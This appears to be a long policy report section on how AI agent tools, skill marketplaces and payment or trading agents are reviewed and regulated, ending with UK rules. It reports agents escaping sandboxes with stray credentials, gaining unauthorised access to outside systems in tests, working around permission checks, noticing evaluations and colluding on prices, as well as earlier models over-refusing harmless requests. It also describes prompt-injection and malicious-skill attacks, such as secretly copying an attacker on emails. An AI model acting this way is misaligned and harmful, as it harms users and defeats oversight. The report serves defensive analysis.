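Reviewers did much of the testing by hand and tried few spoken responses, according to a summary of the study in *A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (2021). They also couldn't read the code behind an app, and the developer could change what the app did after it had passed. The survey recommended automated testing, access to the code and a new check after every change, but noted that these measures could slow approvals. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) concluded that certification still wasn't working on Amazon's or Google's platform, partly because of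 how the companies had built them.

### Custom GPTs

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions. Some custom GPTs send data to outside services through connections called Actions. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions from OpenAI's store and other catalogues. Several Actions collected sensitive information such as passwords, which OpenAI's policy prohibits. Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed what data they collected.

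OpenAI banned GPTs made for romantic companionship, but *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found several by searching the store for "girlfriend". OpenAI also required any GPT that used an outside service to link to a privacy policy, but it didn't review what the policy said, according to *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025). Only 92 of the 109 services in that study had a policy that users could open, and one GPT linked to a placeholder address.

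A much larger audit makes OpenAI's store look better. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 755,297 custom GPTs, which found that 2,051, or about 0.3%, violated policy. Most developers don't try to break the rules, so a store can have few violators even if its reviewers catch very little. The low rate therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's review worked better than Amazon's. The quality of the review matters more once someone starts attacking the store.

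### What the directories check now

On December 17, 2025, OpenAI began accepting apps from outside developers for a new directory in ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). It now calls these apps plugins. A plugin can include a connection to an MCP server, a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol. It can also include skills, which are sets of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

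OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires publishers to verify their identity and prove that they control the server's web domain. After automated checks, publishers of plugins with an MCP server give the review team a demonstration account, five requests that the plugin should handle, three that it should refuse, and a video of it working. Because publishers write these test cases, a dishonest publisher can choose requests that reveal no problems.

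Anthropic relies more on automation. It scans each submitted server for compliance with its policies and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. It later selects some listings flagged as highly useful to its customers for a slower "Verified" review, in which staff run every tool. The closest review therefore doesn't necessarily go to the tools that could do the most harm. Anthropic also warns users that even the Verified review isn't a security audit.

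The official MCP Registry, which Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft support, checks that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in its server's name, but leaves security scanning to others. Its moderation policy says that users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation" and that the registry won't remove a server just because it has security vulnerabilities.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | MCP Registry |
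|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Verified person or business | Verified contact details | Control of a GitHub account or domain |
| Automated scan of tools | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human review before listing | Yes | Only for some listings | No |
| Tools that transfer money | Barred | Barred without written permission | No specific rule |

OpenAI and Anthropic ban some tools even if they are honest. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit plugins that transfer money or cryptocurrency or place investment trades. A plugin can help sell physical goods, but must normally send the customer to the seller's own site to pay. Anthropic also bans software that carries out financial transactions for users. Neither company has a similar ban on running code.

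These bans determine what the companies list, but agents can also use unlisted tools. An Anthropic customer can connect Claude to an unlisted server by entering its address, and Anthropic won't have reviewed that server. Payment networks, which register agents themselves, can separately check an agent when it tries to pay.

Listing review also supports the checks made each time an agent acts. Anthropic requires developers to label each tool as read-only or destructive. Claude can run read-only tools without asking the user but always asks before using a destructive one, so a destructive tool falsely labeled read-only could run without the user having a chance to object. Anthropic also rejects any tool that both reads and changes data. The token in the PocketOS accident combined powers in a similar way.

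### How many listed tools are unsafe

Audits of MCP servers mostly count vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. An honest developer can publish a vulnerable server by mistake, and a malicious server, which its publisher built to do harm, may have no such flaws.

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, ran an ordinary code scanner on 1,899 open-source MCP servers. They then used a specialised scanner to look for tool poisoning, a form of prompt injection in which someone hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. Experiments on agents test how often such attacks work. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, covered far more servers with their own scanner, which checks both code and descriptions. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested live servers on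 the public internet.

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 servers | 7.2% had general vulnerabilities and 5.5% had poisoned tools |
| Li and Gao | 67,057 servers in six registries | 833 (1.2%) were vulnerable and 18 had suspicious descriptions |
| Padilla | 414 running servers | 68 vulnerabilities |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills in two registries | 157 (0.16%) were malicious |

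The first two results partly reflect what each scanner looks for, and a scanner's warning doesn't prove that anyone could exploit the flaw. *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser's paper for the security company Trend Micro, used AI to search more than 19,000 server repositories. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities that the AI identified were exploitable. Other scanners may do better or worse, but the figure shows that a raw count of warnings can greatly overstate the number of exploitable flaws.

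Padilla also found that 91.8% of the servers he tested didn't use OAuth, a standard way for users to log in and grant limited access. Some may not need it, since a server that only publishes weather forecasts has little to protect. More worryingly, the 640 servers he confirmed offered 687 tools that could run system commands without access controls.

Liu and colleagues did the most careful search for malicious tools. They collected skills from two community registries in January 2026 and used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment containing fake passwords, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers independently examined those 762 and confirmed that 157 were malicious. Most of the others were legitimate, such as tools for testing a company's own security.

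Liu and colleagues estimate that 99.6% of the skills this process labels malicious are malicious. For the best method that only read the files without running them, the figure was at most 1.1%. But they calculated the 99.6% from a test set in which half the skills were malicious. In the registries, only about one in 600 was, so there are many more harmless skills to flag by mistake.

Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious. A scanner that catches 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 152 malicious skills and 998 harmless ones. Blocking every flagged skill would punish the honest publishers of those 998 skills. Having a person examine the flagged skills would still be useful, because that means checking 1,150 skills instead of 100,000.

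The 157 confirmed cases are also a minimum. Liu and colleagues rechecked 413 suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed, and about 2% were attacks the process had missed. Another 93% contained code that would run only under conditions the test hadn't triggered. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that initially looked harmless.

Skills are hard to scan partly because the attack is often in plain English. In the confirmed cases, 84% of the problems were in the instruction file. One email skill contained instructions to blind-copy an attacker on messages with several recipients and not to tell the user. Someone copied a legitimate skill for making presentations and added three lines that uploaded the user's files to an outside server.

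Sometimes the harmful code is outside the listing. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills found in real marketplaces, and 607 of them told the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite first. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found 82 skills that concealed their purpose. It also points out that a harmless-looking skill can tell the agent to download a malicious one. A reviewer who reads each listing separately could miss both kinds of attack.

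### OpenClaw's marketplace

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its main marketplace for skills. At the start of 2026, publishing a skill there required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). ClawHub didn't verify publishers' identities, and it relied almost entirely on removing skills after listing rather than reviewing them first.

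Attackers gave malicious skills names similar to popular ones, then inflated their download counts and ratings so that they appeared higher in the listings. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reported that a single account published more than 300 skills disguised as tools for services such as Yahoo Finance and Google Workspace. The skills in this campaign stole saved passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data.

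Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January and published its findings on February 1. VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that the company reviewed all 2,857 skills and judged 341 malicious, 335 of which belonged to one campaign. By February 5, another security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677.

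Other counts of malicious skills differ. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's figure of more than 800, or about a fifth of the marketplace. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 by hand in an old copy of ClawHub, but its researchers didn't have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. They also found that attackers republished the same skill under new names, so the totals depend on whether researchers count the copies.

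Even so, Koi Security's figure of 12% is about 75 times the share that Liu and colleagues found in the other two registries. Their stricter standard of proof may explain some of the gap, but the gap also shows how quickly a few people can fill an open marketplace with malicious listings when each attempt costs almost nothing.

In February OpenClaw began checking every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. ClawHub automatically approves skills that VirusTotal classifies as harmless, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills daily, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). OpenClaw's maintainers cautioned that a cleverly hidden prompt injection could still get through.

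Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, reports that ClawHub has since removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious. On June 1, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help with screening. ClawHub had therefore adopted a form of prior review within weeks of the attack becoming public, without a regulator requiring it.

ClawHub's download counts can't be used to work out how many people the attack harmed, because the attackers had inflated them. Removing the skills couldn't undo the thefts.

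### When a tool changes after approval

A remote MCP server runs on its developer's computers, so a directory can approve the tool's description and test how it behaves, but can't prevent the developer from changing the code the next day. Researchers found the same problem with voice apps in 2020. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) explains that security specialists call it a rug pull when a server becomes malicious after gaining users' trust. Li and Gao found that weak ownership checks in the registries also made it possible for attackers to take over servers that were harmless when approved.

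OpenAI has gone furthest to address changes to tools after approval. It scans published servers every day and compares their tools with the versions it approved. New tools stay unavailable until they pass automated checks. If a developer changes the description of an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the old description until the new one passes. Anthropic lets developers change a listed server's tools without submitting them again, although its policy provides for ongoing reviews.

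But OpenAI keeps a copy of the tool's description, not of the program behind it. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* acknowledges that changes to a server take effect before a scan can find them. For example, a currency converter could pass review and later start recording everything users send it. If its name, description and inputs stayed the same, comparing descriptions would not reveal the change.

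Futures regulators had an easier job than reviewers of agent tools because a contract's written terms were the whole product. A tool's listing only describes code that runs elsewhere, and people may already depend on the tool when that code changes.

Directories have more control over products that consist of files. When a developer updates a plugin in Anthropic's directory, Anthropic scans the new version and keeps offering the old one until the new one passes. This doesn't work if the approved files tell the agent to fetch more code from the internet, which was the most common technique among the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed were malicious. Anthropic prohibits software that makes Claude fetch instructions from outside sources, but it still has to detect violations.

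Reviews can also become outdated because servers disappear. In Padilla's study, 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days, between two rounds of measurement. Many could have been short-lived experiments, but yearly reviews of a registry's listings would give little indication of which servers were running.

### The case for stores

Despite these failures, a store can check who is publishing more easily than users or courts can. One publisher was responsible for 54% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and 12 accounts published the 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub. Attackers could use stolen identities, but they would need a new one each time the store banned them.

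A store can also compare its listings with each other. The 85 skills from the largest publisher in Liu and colleagues' study impersonated different brands but shared 26 identical lines of text. A simple similarity check could have caught the whole group, but a user looking at one skill would have had nothing to compare it with.

Stores can also remove products quickly. The registries had taken down 147 of the 157 malicious skills before Liu and colleagues submitted their paper, and removed the rest later. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority often takes years to close a case, but it has to build a case against a person or company, while the registries only had to delist a skill. The registries acted only after researchers reported the problem, and Liu and colleagues estimate that malicious skills had gone undetected for three months.

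The power to exclude can harm honest developers. OpenAI doesn't say how long a review will take and can remove a plugin at any time without notice, although the developer can appeal. Under its guidelines, plugins should also do things that its own products can't. This may spare users pointless duplicates, but it also protects OpenAI from competition, much as strict state laws once protected small banks from rival investments.

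The effect of removing a tool depends on where it runs. If OpenAI removes a plugin, it is no longer available in ChatGPT. A skill already copied to someone's computer can keep working after a marketplace delists it. When the official registry removes a server, it marks the entry as deleted but leaves the information online, and MCP Registry says only that other catalogues "may" then remove it too.

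## Experiments and usage data on agents that pay, run code or trade

Store reviewers test a tool without knowing which agent will use it. Developers and outside testers can learn more by giving a specific agent a specific power and watching what it does, though how much they learn depends on the power. A few weeks of running a shop can reveal that an agent gives away its stock, but even a long test of one trading agent can't show what happens when it interacts with thousands of others.

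### A shop run by a model

In 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs set up an office vending business in San Francisco for Claude to run. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the instructions, which told the agent to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent could search the web for suppliers and talk to customers on the company's messaging system. It found suppliers quickly, but it lost money over time, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run a vending business.

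Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and more tools. The agent could always see what it had paid for its stock, and it could collect a customer's money before ordering. Weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting them to customers. The quoted prices and delivery times increased but were more realistic.

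Anthropic still didn't give the agent a way to pay suppliers, so a human had to be involved in every purchase. The office trial is therefore better evidence of how an agent prices and sells than of how it would spend money unsupervised. Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

A second agent, added as chief executive, ruled on the shopkeeper's requests to be generous to customers. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved about eight requests for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thinks the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. That is a reason to doubt any scheme in which a model approves the actions of a copy of itself.

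The two agents also nearly broke the 1958 ban on onion futures. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed now. The chief executive proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents, with the two sides settling the difference from the market price in cash. Neither agent objected until another employee told them about the ban. A reviewer examining the shop's tools would have found nothing that looked like access to a futures market, because the agents only needed to send messages to offer such a contract.

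By then Anthropic's employees had largely stopped trying to trick the shopkeeper, which improved its results. Anthropic therefore lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters were keener to trick it and soon obtained the free PlayStation. The OECD's incident monitor also lists illegal offers among the results in *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025). A reviewer who relied on the office figures would have overestimated the agent. A test of a payment agent needs people who will keep trying to steal from it for longer than a few weeks.

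### Agents buying from agents

Shopping agents will increasingly deal with sellers that are also agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simulated market where customers' agents search for businesses, compare offers and pay, while other agents represent the businesses.

When the search tool returned suitable businesses, the best models came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse as the number of options grew. All the models strongly tended to take the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. If real shopping agents behave like this, sellers will compete to answer first instead of improving what they sell.

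The researchers also let some sellers cheat, for example with invented credentials or hidden instructions. Some customer agents resisted, while others sent all their payments to the cheating sellers. A developer that tested its shopping agent only against honest sellers would have missed this difference.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had models negotiate as buyers and sellers. Agents running on stronger models got better deals, and some buyers agreed to pay more than their budget. A payment company can prevent overspending with a fixed limit, but it can't so easily stop an agent from paying $190 for something worth $120. The customer may never find out that a better agent would have paid less.

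These simulations used models that developers have since replaced, so the exact rates are out of date. The test method has a more lasting weakness because its results depend on which other agents are in the market, and an agent's developer doesn't choose them.

### Staying inside the assigned environment

The agent in the PocketOS accident used a token it found in an unrelated file. Anthropic now tests for similar behaviour before releasing a model. It places the model in an isolated computing environment with deliberately weak barriers and counts how often the model uses files or credentials from outside that environment.

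Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, did this in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November. The table lists these figures with two others from tests and monitoring of the same family of models.

| Model | Setting | What happened | How often |
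|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Test with weak barriers | Used outside files or credentials | 39% of scenarios |
| Opus 5.5 | Same test | Same | 3.3% of scenarios |
| Mythos 5.2 | Same test | Same | 3.1% of scenarios |
| Mythos 5 | UK government cybersecurity test | Unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations | 9 of 43 runs |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's monitoring of internal use | Worked around safety or permission checks | Under 0.01% of responses |

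The rates differ so much mainly because they come from different settings. A test with weak barriers shows what an agent does when it has the opportunity, and most ordinary work offers no such opportunity. A reviewer can't use the 3.1% figure to forecast accidents without knowing how often real customers leave a powerful token where an agent can use it.

Even very low fault rates can matter at scale. If one in 10,000 of the agent transactions on Robinhood went wrong, there would be nearly 3,000 faults a day. Such a low rate is also hard to establish by testing. If a fault occurs with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 – p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 fault-free trials that resemble real use.

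According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, in the cases that monitoring caught, the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own, and it sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. This affects the choice of remedy. Narrower permissions work against an overeager agent as well as a malicious one, but punishing the user would do little if the user never asked for the action.

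### When the test itself does harm

The UK figure in the table comes from tests that the government's AI Security Institute ran on Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. They had deliberately left the internet connected, as was then their normal practice, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine runs the model went beyond the exercise. The institute no longer connects such tests to the internet by default.

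In four other incidents, as with Railway's token, the people in charge didn't know everything the agent could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests, built by an outside partner, in which Claude was told it had no internet access. A mistake in the setup had connected it anyway, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

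Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of records, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. The company then searched about 481 million records, looked more closely at 9.2 million of them and found no other case as serious. Few fraud investigators have records nearly as complete. But only Anthropic had all of these records, so an outside regulator would have depended on the company to search them and report what it found.

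These incidents support prior review because they revealed dangerous behaviour. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" partly because of them. But they also had negative effects on people outside the tests. A reviewer that connects an unreleased agent to a real bank or stock exchange is also giving it a power, so the reviewer needs limits too.

### Browsing with a customer's accounts

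An agent that browses the web while logged in to a user's accounts can do most things the user can do on those sites. It also reads text that strangers wrote, so an attacker can hide a prompt injection in a web page or email, perhaps to make the agent forward the user's private messages.

When Anthropic began a small trial of a browser agent in August 2025, it reported in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new defences and 11.2% with them. By that November, it had reduced the rate to about 1% for a newer model, Opus 4.5, in its own browser tests, but wrote that 1% was still a meaningful risk.

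Progress since then has been uneven. Mythos 5.1 resisted attacks better than any earlier Anthropic model on an outside benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. An upgrade can therefore make an approved agent more resistant to one kind of attack but less resistant to another.

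A published success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt has a 1% chance and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also look for a method that works and reuse it. Two developers can therefore publish very different rates for equally vulnerable agents. To compare the agents, a reviewer would have to test both with the same attacks and the same number of attempts.

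Developers respond to poor results partly by limiting what their agents can do. At the start of its browser trial, Anthropic limited access to 1,000 users and blocked the agent from financial services, adult content and pirated content. When OpenAI launched the agent in its Atlas browser in October 2025, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions, and it paused on sensitive sites such as those of banks. Both companies carried out a form of prior review on themselves, which let them release a browser agent that was useful for research and shopping while restricting it where a successful attack would do the most harm.

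Lists of blocked sites leave gaps. An online shop isn't a financial service, but it may hold a customer's saved card, and access to an email account is often enough to reset the passwords to the customer's other accounts.

Withholding capabilities also prevents some harmless uses, as Anthropic's newest release helps to show. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Fable refuses many cybersecurity and biology tasks. Anyone can use Fable, whereas organisations must apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026). In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Pogorelec, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as strong. If so, many of the requests that the earlier version blocked were probably harmless, and blocking them inconvenienced users without improving safety.

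### Trading programs that learn not to compete

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that trading programs can collude, a danger that testing a single program could not reveal. They simulated a market in which several programs received private information about an asset's value, and each learned by trial and error which orders earned the most. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

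When several informed traders compete to buy a share they know is underpriced, their orders reveal what they know and push up the price, so most of their profit disappears. They would all earn more if each bought only a little and kept the price low. But each would then be tempted to buy more than the others, so economists would normally expect this restraint to break down.

In the simulations, the trading programs' shared restraint often lasted, for either of two reasons. If there was little random trading by others, the programs could detect from the price when one of them had traded too aggressively. They learned to respond by trading aggressively too, which made it unprofitable to abandon the restraint. If there was a lot of random trading, aggressive trading was harder to detect. But aggressive orders sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the programs wrongly learned to avoid them.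 Because they all learned in the same way, they all became too cautious.

In both cases, the programs earned more than they would have under competition and prices reflected less of the programs' information, at the expense of other investors.

This is a problem for later enforcement as well as prior review. Competition law usually requires an agreement between rivals, but there was none, and no programmer had intended the result. A regulator could watch for suspiciously high profits, but it would have to show what prices would have been under competition. Each order could look normal on its own, as in the Jane Street case.

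The programs in the study were much simpler than a language model and learned over a very large number of rounds in a simplified market, so the results don't show that agents on Robinhood will behave this way. Language models may need fewer rounds, however. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had models set prices for competing firms, and the models soon settled on prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions raised or lowered prices. A reviewer would therefore need to look at an agent's instructions as well as its model and tools, but customers write some of those instructions after release.

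### Language models as traders

Trials of language models as traders have mostly tested whether they make money. In late 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a contest called Alpha Arena. After a little over two weeks, the Qwen model had gained about 22% and the DeepSeek model had a small profit. The other four had lost money, including GPT-5, which had lost more than 60%.

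Such a short contest in one volatile market can't separate skill from luck, and newer models have replaced all six. The contest does show how far agents with the same money and task can diverge. A reviewer would find it more useful to know whether the agents kept within their limits on borrowing and position size, since an agent that follows its customer's limits is doing its job even if it is unlucky.

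Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, simulated a stock market whose traders were language models with different strategies. The market produced some familiar patterns, including bubbles. The models followed their instructions closely, even when this lost them money. Lopez-Lira warned that similar models given similar prompts could react the same way at once and destabilise prices.

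This is the danger Roberts raised about Robinhood. Studying it would require running many copies of the most popular agents together, with customers' real instructions. A broker whose customers choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is better placed to run such a test than either company, because each developer lacks the other's agents.

### Which tools agents hold

Reviewers with limited time need to know which powers agents commonly use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted what tools do, whereas the registry scans counted flaws and malicious listings. The study covered about 177,000 tools from public MCP servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026, and separated those that only read information or help with reasoning from those that change something, such as a file or a bank balance.

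Tools that change something grew from 27% to 65% of use over those 16 months. Software development accounted for 67% of all tools and 90% of server downloads. Most of the tools that change something did tasks of medium importance, such as editing files, but some could carry out financial transactions.

Code execution is therefore already common, while payment is a small but growing part of the total. This is a reason to review payment tools first, since there are fewer of them and customers don't yet depend on them. However, the study couldn't include private tools that companies build for themselves, and banks are unlikely to publish the tools that move their customers' money. Download counts are also a better measure of interest in a tool than of how often agents use it.

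Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of its customers' activity. Software engineering made up nearly half of the actions that agents took through the company's programming interface. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. If a regulator could reliably identify these actions, it could require a check before each one and leave nearly all others alone. However, Anthropic used a model to classify the actions, working from records that showed only part of what each agent was doing.

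### How often users say yes

A check before each action works only if the reviewer considers each request carefully. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine. The shop's chief executive approved about 89% of requests, and many of those approvals were bad decisions. To tell careful approval from habit, a researcher would need to mix some dangerous requests in with the ordinary ones and count how many of the dangerous ones users refuse.

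Many users stop approving each action and let the agent run without asking. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, new users of its coding agent did this in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. This is sensible if mistakes can be undone, as they usually can in a coding project with saved versions, but it would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

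Anthropic responded by having another model judge most actions and block the risky ones. In the company's tests, this checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. That miss rate is high for a check on payments. But human checks can fail too, as when Citigroup's trader overrode several hundred warnings with one click, and the checker may still do better than a tired person who clicks "yes" to everything.

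Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that constant requests for approval wear people out, and that checks should come just before actions that are important or hard to reverse. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents to see which safeguards an outsider could find described, but didn't measure fatigue. Forty clearly described access to tools, and 37 clearly described monitoring. Only six clearly showed where the system would stop for a check, and two explained how to recover from a mistake.

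The developers may have safeguards they don't describe, and Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with more technical detail than usual. The missing information would still be a problem for a reviewer, because a company applying for approval of a payment agent would have to state at what point a person can still stop the payment. Much of what companies now publish doesn't include this.

### How long a test result lasts

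Models increasingly behave as if they know they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A reviewer needs to know whether this changes what the model does, because an agent that is careful only when it suspects a test would pass a review and then behave worse with customers' money. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic linked such awareness to a real choice by the model in 43% of its audit records, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models, but said little about the direction in which the choices changed.

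Test results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic published its tests of Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 69 days later. The SEC's shortened procedure for commodity funds can take about 75 days, so a review of that length started on September 1 would have ended after Mythos 5.2 was released. The research organisation METR (2026) tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 before release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Such an upgrade may let an agent do more with the same permissions.

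A review of the tools an agent is given stays valid longer than a review of its model, because an agent whose account holds $200 can spend only $200 whichever model it uses. The review doesn't have to be repeated for every model release, but it isn't permanent, since a stronger model could still persuade someone to raise the limit or find a way around it.

A test also needs a pass mark. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, generally agrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk. But he complains that the company doesn't say what result would have crossed it, and doubts that judging a series of small increases this way would reveal a sudden jump soon enough. Tests of agents could have the same problem. A developer that finds attacks succeed 1% of the time could release the agent because that is a great improvement on 11%,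 or hold it back because 1% is too dangerous for an agent with access to a bank account. Unless somebody sets the acceptable rate before the test, the developer chooses it after seeing the result, when it already has a product ready to sell.

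## Current rules on agents that pay or trade

India makes its stock exchanges approve the trading algorithms that brokers offer to ordinary investors. The UK, Singapore, the United States and the European Union don't require anyone to approve each AI agent before it can pay or trade. They rely mostly on licences for the firms involved, checks by banks and brokers, and punishment afterwards if something goes wrong. Much of what regulators have written specifically about agents is still guidance or plans.

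### The UK licenses the firm

A firm needs permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to provide most financial services in the UK. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on November 24, 2026, sets out what the regulator expects of banks, technology companies and social media platforms that offer agents.

The FCA is most concerned about agents that take actions as well as give information. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports that if an agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, the firm behind it must work out which of those activities need permission. A company can't avoid this by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament decides which activities the FCA regulates. Financial advice can also need permission, according to Albu (2026) in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic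 AI in financial services*, so an agent that never moves money isn't automatically exempt.

Some products will need permission at launch and others only later. Suppose a company releases an agent that explains how savings accounts work, then connects it to a payment tool six months later so that it can move customers' savings. The company may now need a licence, even if the model is the same. Under UK law, a new affordance such as this tool can therefore create a need for permission. Sharkey and colleagues also wanted auditors to examine new affordances.

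The FCA reviews the firm rather than the agent, so a payment company that already has a licence can generally add an agent without seeking new approval. A US futures exchange also needs a licence, but it must then certify each new contract and publish its reasons. UK payment firms have no equivalent duty for each new agent. They must still show that they understand how autonomous their systems are and what controls would work under stress. Their senior managers remain responsible even if another company built the AI.

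Not every developer needs a licence. Buckingham Capital Consulting, which advises payment firms, notes that a business can stay outside payment regulation if it supplies technology to a licensed institution and doesn't provide the payment service itself. The licensed institution then has to review the developer's agent and decide whether it is safe enough, though it probably knows less about the model than the developer does.

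Banks also have to deal with agents that their customers use. The FCA has asked firms to consider whether they should accept a payment ordered by an agent, or one from a digital wallet that an agent controls. It hasn't answered the question, so two banks could reasonably treat the same agent differently.

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation is a crime, and customers can usually get out of the resulting contracts and recover their money. The FCA says it will intervene if it has to. The threat of enforcement works better against identifiable companies with an office in Britain than against an anonymous programmer who publishes a payment tool in an open registry.

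### The Mills Review

In January 2026 the FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executives, to review how AI would change financial services for consumers. His report, the Mills Review, came out in July. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, research for the FCA suggests that around a fifth of UK adults may be likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they have set. But another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, reports that the Mills Review found 45% of consumers saw no benefit from AI in their day-to-day finances.

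Mills recommended that the FCA develop a framework for what he calls agentic finance. The framework should let consumers give an agent authority that is bounded, revocable and verifiable. A bounded authority might let an agent spend up to £50 a week at two named supermarkets. The customer could revoke it, and the supermarkets would then stop accepting it. The supermarkets could also verify that the customer granted it and what it covers.

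In the shirt purchase Luitel describes, the shop could have checked an authority like this before completing the sale. The Mills Review found that the UK has no standard way to delegate authority across several firms, because current methods of consent require a person to approve something at a particular moment. The UK also doesn't define an agent's identity. Companies have begun to write their own standards, which may not work together.

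The review also calls for firms to keep records of who the customer and agent were, what authority the agent had, what data it relied on and what it did. These records would help settle individual complaints. If the FCA could examine many of them together, it could also look for patterns no single firm would notice, such as thousands of agents moving savings out of the same bank on the same afternoon.

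Addleshaw Goddard's summary includes a prediction that firms will probably insist on a person approving each action if nobody knows who is liable when an agent causes a loss. Unclear liability could therefore slow agents down as much as a formal approval requirement would, without anyone having examined whether the agents are safe.

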